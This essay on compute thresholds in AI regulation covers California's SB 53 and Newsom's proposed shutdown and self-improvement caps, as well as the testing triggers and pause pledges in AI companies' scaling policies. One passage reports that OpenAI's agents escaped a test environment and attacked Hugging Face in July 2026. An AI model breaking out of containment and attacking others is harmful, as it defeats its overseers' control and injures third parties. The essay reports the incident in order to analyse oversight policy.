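On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking Congress to act. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before commercial release. Such assessments are easier to require with a compute threshold than with any test of a finished model.

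David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the same day. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train the leading models. It would then cover developers of much weaker systems, who can less easily afford to comply, and give large companies an advantage over them.

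Sacks's objection is weak against the framework that Baker Botts describes, because a start-up that spends $16 million on a training run would meet neither the revenue test nor the spending test. The objection is much stronger against a law that adopts the compute threshold without those tests. SB 53 imposes duties such as transparency and incident reporting on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Lowering that law's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would extend those duties to smaller companies, unless the Legislature also changed who has to comply.

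McCandlish's and Sacks's figures could both be true, although they appear to conflict. McCandlish was talking about most of one company's models, which come in several sizes, while Sacks was talking about leading models in general. They may also be counting different stages of training. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the leading companies have largely stopped publishing compute figures. SB 53 has the same difficulty, since a law with a numerical threshold needs someone other than the company to check the number.

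Both figures can also support a lower threshold. If leading models use 10²⁷ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers them by a wide margin, along with many weaker models. If most leading models use less than 10²⁶, the present threshold misses them. Missing leading models is a more serious error than covering weaker ones, because the threshold determines which models anyone must test. The case for a lower threshold combined with a company-size criterion is therefore stronger than the case for keeping 10²⁶.

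### California's plan

Lowering the compute threshold would not have closed the gap in SB 53 that drew the most attention in 2026. The law requires companies to report a loss of control when it results in death or bodily injury. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was injured, so that clause did not cover the attack. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this requirement as a high bar for reporting.

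Newsom ordered a review on 18 September. He asked for recommendations on covering incidents like the Hugging Face attack, placing independent evaluators inside companies and requiring an emergency shutoff, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, to 16 November and attributes it to the state's Government Operations Agency, working with the emergency services office and outside experts. Newsom presented the 85-page report in Washington two days later and called it "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

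*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the governor's main proposals as state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. The list does not include a new compute threshold, but the threshold affects the other proposals because any duty placed on "frontier developers" applies only to companies that meet the definition. If a developer can match the abilities of models above the threshold with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the strictest standards will not apply to it unless the Legislature changes the definition.

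The proposed shutdown power would depend on evidence of danger rather than size. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The proposal would become binding only if the Legislature passed it.

### Limiting the compute spent on AI research

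The report's proposal on self-improvement uses compute in a different way. A legal threshold for training a single model doesn't measure how fast a company is getting better at building models. A company could run a hundred experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, using 10²⁶ in total, without any of them crossing the threshold. Those experiments may lead to the next tenfold gain in efficiency.

Under the California plan, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and is campaigning for the plan, calls this the part he cares about most. The news outlet CalMatters confirms that the plan would require companies to disclose the compute they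 use to automate AI development and would let the government limit the use of AI to design AI.

Some evidence on what drives progress supports the idea. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that growth in the compute used for experiments accounts for just under half of the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. This estimate depends on their assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress in algorithms. It also includes experiments that people run, which the California cap would not restrict.

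A cap on the share of compute that a company gives to AI-run research causes only a one-time delay unless the state keeps lowering the cap. Suppose a company gives 30% of its compute to this research and the state limits it to 10%. The research compute falls by two-thirds at once. But if the company's total compute quadruples every year, the research compute returns to its old level after log 3 / log 4 of a year, or about nine and a half months, and keeps growing with the total. A cap on the amount of research compute would hold until someone raised it.

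The other difficulty is measuring research compute. Training compute is easy to count because an operation in a training run looks the same whatever its purpose, but a cap on research compute depends on purpose. The same AI system may fix a fault in a customer's product and then rewrite training software on the same chips. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling the work. An evaluator inside the company could check the labels, but the plan's supporters admit that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every leading company in depth.

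Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a softer version. The lead authors work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. If slowing it proves necessary, they would have the government specify the level of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They stress that this strategy will be impossible without preparation, including giving the government more visibility into how far companies have automated their research.

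California may not move quickly enough to test its own version. By default, a law that the Legislature passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin thinks AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, far earlier than most forecasts. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report and said he supports standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he did not mention the cap.

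## Compute triggers in companies' scaling policies

Several companies had written plans for managing catastrophic risks before SB 53 required them. These early plans relied on scaling laws more directly than the statutes do, because effective compute determined how soon a company had to test its model again.

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first such policy from a major AI company. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies.

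### What a scaling policy contains

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published commitment to make further scaling or release depend on tests and safeguards. The developer names dangerous abilities in advance (its capability thresholds), describes how it will test for them, lists the safeguards it must have before going further, and decides when it must test again.

Anthropic based its thresholds on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave an attacker little that a search engine wouldn't. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. A model also counted as level 3 if further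 work could bring out the ability for less than 1% of the original training cost, because someone who stole the model could do that work too.

Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals were unlikely to defeat and that even a government could defeat only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, outside experts had to have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. The security had to come first because a stolen model can be misused even if the company never releases it. If tests during training reached the warning threshold before the security was ready, Anthropic promised to pause. If the model had already passed into the next level, the company would lock down its weights (its parameters) and senior staff would consider deleting them.

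### Why the testing interval needs a scaling law

Serious tests for dangerous abilities are slow because testers usually have to fine-tune the model first, and some of the work needs specialists in biology or computer security. A company can't repeat the tests every day of a training run that lasts for months, so it has to know how long a reassuring result stays valid.

Scaling laws can help a company decide how often to test its models. If ability rises gradually with effective compute, a model slightly larger than a tested one should be only slightly more able, so the company can wait until the model has grown by some fixed factor before testing again. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic described this as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

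The size of the compute increase that triggers a new test affects how much a model's abilities can change between tests. Whitfill and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.454, which means that a fourfold increase in training compute makes the tasks a model can complete 1.9 times as long. A model that managed 30-minute tasks at one test would then manage tasks of nearly an hour at the next. A twofold increase makes the tasks 1.4 times as long, and a sixfold increase makes them 2.3 times as long.

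Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, called for tests at every twofold increase. Anthropic gave test-set loss as an example of how to track effective compute, and the page with its rule links to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper and to "Predictability and Surprise", Anthropic's paper on predictable loss and unpredictable abilities.

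Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 1.0) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that uses scaling laws to combine a model's size, data, compute and algorithmic progress. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with DeepMind's 2022 recipe, in which model size grows as the square root of compute, so six times the compute gives a model 2.45 times as large. OpenAI's 2020 recipe would have made it 3.7 times as large.

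#### How often the tests come round

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a company passes an *m*-fold step every

$$12 \times \frac{\log m}{\log g} \text{ months}$$

The table covers the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* implies, 10× to 30× a year, with 15× as a middle value.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold steps (OpenAI, 2023) | Fourfold steps (Anthropic, 2023) | Sixfold steps (Google DeepMind, 2024) |
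|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 15× | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30× | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |

At 15× a year, OpenAI would test about four times a year, Anthropic twice, and Google DeepMind three times in two years.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests for every three months of progress in fine-tuning and similar work. At 15× a year, effective compute only doubles in three months, so a test would usually come due under the three-month rule before the compute rule. Effective compute would have to grow more than 256× a year to quadruple in less than three months. But a company's compute doesn't grow smoothly, since each new generation of models is trained in one large run, and the compute rule mattered most during these jumps. If the next model uses 20 times the effective compute of the last one, training passes the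 fourfold and sixteenfold marks before it ends, and Anthropic's 2023 rule required a test at each.

#### The safety buffer

Tests run at fixed intervals can miss the moment when a model crosses a threshold, so Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, when a model would still need about a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm is set at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, just below the alarm threshold, and doesn't test again until effective compute has grown fourfold, to 396. The alarm goes off at that test, when the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. If effective compute grows 15× a year, that leaves about eight weeks to finish the tests and decide what to do.

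Google DeepMind set both its interval and its buffer at sixfold. In the same worst case, its next test would come at 594 units, when the model was almost at the threshold. Only the three-month rule, or an alarm that went off earlier than required, would give the company time to react.

### Hard cases for the rule

#### Gains from reinforcement learning, tools and prompting

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. The low end is more than a fourfold step, and the high end is more than three times Anthropic's buffer. Tracking test-set loss could miss the gain entirely, because reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text.

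Companies added a calendar rule to catch improvements that compute triggers miss. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold compute trigger but let such improvements build up for six months instead of three before a full new assessment. Anthropic said it measured these gains in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. The rule is workable when improvements come steadily, but weak when a single new method, such as the long chains of reasoning that OpenAI introduced with o1, arrives the week after a test.

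Testers also have to use the best available methods to bring out an ability, and sometimes they don't. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that this made little difference because its models were still far from the thresholds.

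#### A more able model that used less compute

Suppose a company tests a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, then trains another with 4 × 10²⁵ operations using methods that are 12 times as efficient. Training compute has fallen by 60%, but effective compute has risen to 4.8 times that of the tested model, so a rule that requires a new test after a fourfold increase in effective compute would apply. Such a rule has an advantage over the statutory thresholds, which according to McCandlish miss most of the Claude models of 2026.

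A company can't calculate effective compute from its electricity use alone. It has to measure how well the new model performs and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic planned to do this during pre-training with a weighted mix of tests in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. In practice, the compute rule became a simple, frequent test of general ability that the company used to decide when to run more demanding tests of dangerous abilities. This is a sensible use, but it gives less notice than a compute budget fixed months ahead. Outsiders also can't check the result, because it depends on the company's own tests and earlier models.

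#### An abrupt ability between two tests

A model might suddenly gain an ability just after a test. But in the earlier example of 20-token answers, a model that starts with a per-token accuracy of 82% would get 2%, 6%, 17% and 48% of whole answers right in tests at successive fourfold steps. A tester who watched these scores closely would see the ability coming.

The warning threshold is hard to set because it depends on how a model's score grows with compute. If a model becomes dangerous when it gets half of its answers right, a sixfold compute buffer requires a warning at 13%. A tester who assumed that the score grew in proportion to compute would set the threshold at 8%, and one who chose a score a little below the danger level, say 40%, would have almost no buffer. The sixfold buffer therefore relied on a prediction of how each dangerous ability grows with scale.

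Within a year, Anthropic reported in the same log entry that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It relied instead on observation and rough estimates, and considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

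The 2024 version dropped the fixed buffer. It instead required Anthropic to show, after a full assessment, that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with foreseeable improvements, or else to act as if the model had reached it. This handles uncertainty better than a number nobody can verify, because the company must strengthen its safeguards when it is unsure whether a model is below the threshold. The requirement also gets harder to meet as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

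### How the companies rewrote the rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) no longer includes the fourfold step. It lists no changes to testing intervals since version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, so the step must have been removed in that rewrite.

In its place, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and its riskiest internal ones, the evidence about their abilities, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

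| Policy | Compute step | Other trigger for testing or review | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold | Every 3 months | Sixfold |
| OpenAI (December 2023) | Twofold | | |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | Sixfold, as an aim | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold |
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Fourfold | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar gains | Informal forecasts |
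| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | None | First external release, or a material gain in ability | Alarm levels it can adjust |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, or a significantly more capable model | None |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer ties assessments to a set multiple of compute. The company now assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions of the same model, it uses characteristics such as size and general benchmark scores to judge whether abilities have risen enough to require another full assessment. It still aims for its alarms to go off before a model can reach a threshold between assessments, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. OpenAI has also replaced its 2023 framework with a second version.

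The newer triggers are better at catching gains from reinforcement learning and tools, which never fitted a compute scale well, but worse at adjusting to a change of pace. A footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives an example of normal progress in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold "effective scaleup". At that pace, effective compute grows threefold in the six months that may pass between Risk Reports, which is within the old fourfold step. If progress doubles, the footnote explains, a year brings an 81-fold increase, so six months brings a ninefold one, more than the old sixfold buffer. A compute rule would have required tests twice as often without being revised, while the new policy relies on Anthropic noticing that a model is significantly more capable.

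The 81-fold figure belongs to the definition of a threshold, the only part of the policy that still uses effective compute. Anthropic will consider its AI to have automated AI research if that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if overall AI progress runs at double the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to test, and now uses it to help judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

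### What became of the pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay new models or both whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's scaling policy. Anthropic planned to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It specifically ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were already as dangerous, because it feared a race to the bottom. But it reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling recklessly towards a catastrophe.

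The 2024 version made the pledge precise for models that needed level 3 security. If Anthropic could not provide that security, it would not train any model with at least as much effective compute as the model that had triggered the requirement. The company could also use temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and expected to rarely need anything more drastic.

Version 3.0 made the pledge conditional on the rest of the industry. Anthropic now commits to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research:

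- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

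Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if one company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. In April 2026, after readers asked about the wording, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

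Google DeepMind's position has moved in a similar direction. In 2024 it said that if a model's test results triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or take additional steps such as running more precise tests. Under the 2026 version, Google DeepMind can judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, and it considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether a release is acceptable.

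Anthropic also dropped a promise that would have forced it to plan further ahead. In 2023 it promised to define level 4 and its tests before first training a level 3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025 without having published those tests. A spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic did record the decision in the March 2025 entry of its change log, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

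### The postponement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training. It had set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* adds that he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress.

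The reports describe a voluntary postponement of the kind that the April clarification allows. No compute trigger caused it, since Anthropic's policy no longer has one, and Amodei did not point to a failed test. Neither report mentions the commitment that would apply if Anthropic had a clear lead. It is doubtful that this commitment would apply, since Amodei noted that only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

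Current models' abilities seem to have mattered more than forecasts from scale. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a number Amodei described as typical of what AI was now uncovering across the industry. Attackers can use the same ability to look for a way to reach model weights. Amodei was also worried about AI systems designing their successors. Mint reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic's AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI tools. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, although the policy compares progress with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, rather than with the previous year.

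Scale still explains why the company delayed pre-training in particular. A new pre-training run produces a more capable model, which is a more valuable target for thieves. Anthropic's old policy required security to be in place before the company trained a dangerous model, and the company followed the same order here without waiting for a test result that required it. The six-week delay is small in terms of scale. If effective compute grows 15× a year, it grows about 1.4× in six weeks, less than the twofold increase at which OpenAI once planned to test. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where rivals are months apart. OpenAI's pauses earlier in 2026 had followed incidents, so Anthropic's decision is better evidence that a company will slow down before something goes wrong. However, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have started in November.

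### Whether the policies license scaling

Critics object that responsible scaling policies, as the name implies, presuppose that companies will build more powerful models, so meeting a policy's conditions looks like permission. Some passages do read that way. Anthropic's 2024 version lists the circumstances in which the company "may also continue to train more capable models", and Google DeepMind deems any model below its thresholds acceptable for further development. The critics expect a public that hears of thresholds and safety levels to assume that someone has established that scaling is safe, even though the company wrote the conditions and judges whether it has met them.

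The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira has made a broader version of this complaint about Anthropic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him saying that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Other critics accept the idea of a scaling policy but find the companies' versions too loose. According to the post *DeepMind's “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, the sixfold rule was only an aim, and DeepMind tied no test result in advance to a particular safeguard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the 2026 version, finds improvements but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

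Defenders reply that companies were scaling before they had any policy and didn't need permission, and that a policy gives employees, journalists and legislators something specific to hold them to. Obsolete couldn't have reported that Anthropic had departed from its promise on level 4 if the company hadn't published that promise. Anthropic also calls its policy a "forcing function" that got difficult work done, and it put level 3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The policies haven't prevented legislation such as SB 53, and in June 2026 Amodei argued that it was time to move beyond transparency to binding rules that would let authorities block the release of unsafe models.

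The reply is convincing for the parts of the policies that companies have kept, such as tests, published results and stronger security, but much less convincing for the promise to stop. The critics expected a company to rewrite its conditions when they began to constrain it, and Anthropic weakened its pledge in the same month that it reported growing difficulty in ruling out that its models had reached one of its own thresholds. Its argument about careless competitors may be right, but those competitors existed in 2023, when it made the pledge without a condition about them.

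## Which benefits needed the knowledge to be public

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have written their testing rules even if scaling laws had not been public, because their own staff knew the formulas. Cotra and Barnett worked outside those companies and relied on published work. The benefit of publication therefore depends on whether people outside the companies needed the knowledge.

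A company can keep what it knows about scaling private, as companies do with the best current training methods. It can also share that knowledge in confidence with a government. Executive Order 14110 required something similar by making companies report planned training runs to officials. Or a company can publish the knowledge, which makes it available to rivals as well as to judges, journalists and academics.

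A publication's counterfactual benefit is the benefit that would not have existed without it. If a forecaster used the 2020 paper to reach an estimate she would otherwise have reached a year later, the paper's counterfactual benefit is the extra year of notice.

### Withholding the two papers

Suppose that OpenAI never published its January 2020 paper and DeepMind never published its March 2022 paper. Instead, each company briefed officials in Washington, London and Brussels, gave them its formulas and answered their questions. The companies still built and sold the same models. Suppose also that nobody else published similar results, which is unrealistic but makes the papers' role easier to see.

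Companies' testing rules would survive almost unchanged without public scaling laws. Anthropic's fourfold step and Google DeepMind's sixfold step applied to each company's own models, and both companies employed people who had worked on the original papers. A developer without such staff could fit its own curve cheaply on small models. Outside scrutiny would suffer more, because readers of Google DeepMind's policy would need a public estimate of how much a model changes over a sixfold step to judge whether that step was too wide.

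Companies would also have had early warning if scaling laws had stayed private. OpenAI could have given officials its predictions for GPT-4, but the officials would have had few independent experts to ask whether the method was sound. Much of the work on whether scale predicts abilities, including Zhang and colleagues' curves of attainable scores, came from researchers who had not trained the models they studied.

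In one respect, though, officials in the imagined world could be better off than they are now. When AI models' cyber abilities rose above the UK AI Security Institute's trend in 2026, a list of each model's training compute would have helped the Institute judge whether larger training runs explained the jump. Published exponents could not do that, so a confidential briefing on compute would have been more useful to the Institute than either paper.

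A legal compute threshold requires legislators to believe that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and regulators to learn how much compute each model used. Neither group needs to know the scaling exponent. They can set and enforce a 10²⁶ threshold without knowing whether ten times the compute cuts the loss by 3% or by 11%.

A president can issue an order based on a private briefing, and the federal order of June 2026 already relies on classified benchmarks. The EU AI Act would have been harder to base on private evidence. The Act states its reason for using compute, and providers may contest how their models are classified, which is difficult if only the regulator has seen the evidence behind that reason. Legislators could still have cited the public fact that GPT-3 was better than its smaller predecessors, but that shows only that scaling had worked so far.

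Forecasting would have lost the most if scaling laws had stayed private. The Direct Approach would not exist, because it takes its whole compute requirement from DeepMind's formula. METR's trend in task length would look the same, because it uses no scaling law. Officials could still have made private forecasts if companies had shared the formulas with them, but the documented effects of the public forecasts were on people such as Holden Karnofsky, whom no company would have briefed.

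The table shows the smallest group that has to know each fact for the benefit to work. "Government" means a confidential report to officials would be enough.

| Benefit | 1. Loss falls predictably | 2. Exponents | 3. Recipe for splitting compute | 4. Each model's compute | 5. How abilities move with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Developer | Developer | Not needed | Developer, plus government for an outside check | Developer, plus government for an outside check |
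| Forecasts | Public | Public, for methods that start from loss | Not needed | Public | Public |
| Legal thresholds | Public | Not needed | Not needed | Government | Public, in rough form |
| Company triggers | Developer | Developer | Not needed | Developer | Developer |

Compute thresholds in law rely on public knowledge that loss falls predictably with compute. The rough link between compute and abilities also has to be public, because the laws target capable models rather than low loss as such. Developers have to disclose how much compute they used, but only to the regulator.

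#### Did anything need the recipe?

The empty column for the recipe may look wrong, because the Direct Approach seems to use it. Barnett and Besiroglu had to know the least compute that reaches a given loss, which assumes that the developer splits its budget well. But they did not need to know what the split is. For any budget *C*, the lowest loss that DeepMind's formula allows is

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

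where *k* is a constant. With the corrected values of α and β, γ is 0.178. Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10²³ operations and had an excess loss of 0.16. Getting that down to 0.0044, the Direct Approach's midpoint, then takes about 3 × 10³² operations, the same answer that the full formula gives. This shorter version contains neither the model's size nor the amount of text, so DeepMind could have published it alone and the forecasters would have lost nothing.

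The full formula reveals the recipe for dividing compute between model size and training data. Anyone can minimise the formula for a fixed compute budget and find that the best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), or 0.51. The exponents and the recipe were published together, but a company that wanted to help forecasters without helping rivals could have separated them.

If a model's maker discloses only its size, outsiders can't use the recipe to check the model against a legal compute threshold, because the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 90. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of training operations is 120 times the square of the number of parameters. This formula works for Chinchilla, which followed the recipe. For Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, it gives 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, about a ninetieth of the true figure, because Meta trained the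 model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### What publication adds to a briefing

Private briefing has two weaknesses that the table doesn't show. First, officials can end a confidential arrangement, as President Trump ended the reporting duties of Executive Order 14110 after 15 months, but they can't rescind a published paper. Second, California's plan would let a developer challenge a shutdown order in court, and the judge would need evidence that both sides could examine.

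The strongest argument for publishing is that it let others correct mistakes in the early results. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's recipe, and Epoch AI corrected DeepMind's constants. If the companies had briefed officials privately instead, neither would have known what the other had said. Officials would have had two incompatible recipes and no outside researchers to explain the difference.

This matters most for forecasts, because they use the exact numbers. The mistakes did not affect the rough claim that larger models do better, so legislation with a compute threshold would have been the same.

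### Others were close

A team at the Chinese technology company Baidu published the basic pattern more than two years before OpenAI's paper, so it is wrong to assume that nobody else would have published it. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was 0.066 and was almost the same for two quite different designs.

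Their law concerned data, but their results also imply a rough law for compute. The best size for a word model grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69. If every model reads its text the same number of times, compute therefore grows as data to the power 1.69. Loss fell with data at an exponent of 0.066, so it falls with compute at an exponent of 0.066/1.69, or 0.039. The same calculation gives 0.053 for models that predict the next character. OpenAI's figure, for a different kind of model, was 0.050. Hestness and colleagues also wrote that such curves might show how much compute a given accuracy would require, and that faster chips should bring predictable gains.

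People noticed. KDnuggets' *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a review of the paper, called it a study that could even affect company strategies. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, then put data and model size into one formula, four months before OpenAI's paper. Its core is

$$\epsilon(m,n) = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c_{\infty}$$

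where *n* is the amount of data, *m* is the number of parameters and c_∞ is a floor. DeepMind's formula of 2022 has the same form. Working from models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted the error at full scale to within about 5% on average, for both images and text. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, so they had not shown that the pattern would hold for anything like GPT-3.

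Dario Amodei, who worked at Baidu before joining OpenAI, describes an even earlier start in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. From late 2014 he noticed that speech models improved as he and his colleagues added data, size and training time, though they did not measure this precisely. He says he became convinced sometime between 2014 and 2017, and that a few others reached similar views around then. A recollection ten years later is weaker evidence than a dated paper, but it fits what his former colleagues published.

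There is less evidence about the recipe. Hestness and colleagues studied which model size learns best from a fixed amount of data, not how to spend a fixed training budget. According to *Is the scaling race finally on?*, a post written a week after DeepMind's paper appeared, the paper's results matched OpenAI's strategic decisions over the previous year or so. If that is right, OpenAI had worked out much of the recipe privately and DeepMind's paper mostly informed everyone else. But this is an outsider's inference from OpenAI's behaviour.

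#### What rediscovery does to the accounts

Suppose another group would have published an equivalent of OpenAI's 2020 paper 18 months later, in mid-2021. The first scaling policy came 44 months after OpenAI's paper and Executive Order 14110 came 45 months after it, so both would probably have happened anyway, and the paper deserves little credit for them. It also deserves little blame for a rival's decision in 2023 to train a larger model, since the rival would have had the equivalent paper by then. Defending the publication on the grounds that others were about to find the same thing therefore means giving up most of the credit for the scaling laws' benefits as well.

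Cotra's 2020 report falls inside the 18 months, but even she could have made a forecast from the 2017 paper, though a worse one. If the best model size grows as data to the power 0.69, the data a model needs grows as its size to the power 1.45, whereas she used 0.8. Holding the data for a model of GPT-3's size fixed, the higher exponent raises the data requirement for her much larger model about 125-fold. At growth of 11.25-fold a year, that moves the forecast date by two years.

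OpenAI's 2020 paper may have made a difference even though the Baidu paper came first. Hestness and colleagues' results were public for two years, and no legislator or prominent forecaster is known to have used them in that time. OpenAI's paper covered a far wider range of compute, used the design that later models share, and came out a few months before GPT-3 showed what scale could do. Without OpenAI's paper, a rediscovery might have drawn as little attention as the first discovery did. But GPT-3 would still have been released, and many people may have learned what scale could do from the model rather than from the paper.

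### Secrecy about compute in 2026

The companies now withhold different facts from those in the thought experiment. The formulas are public, but the compute used to train most closed models is not, so we can observe what is lost by keeping it secret.

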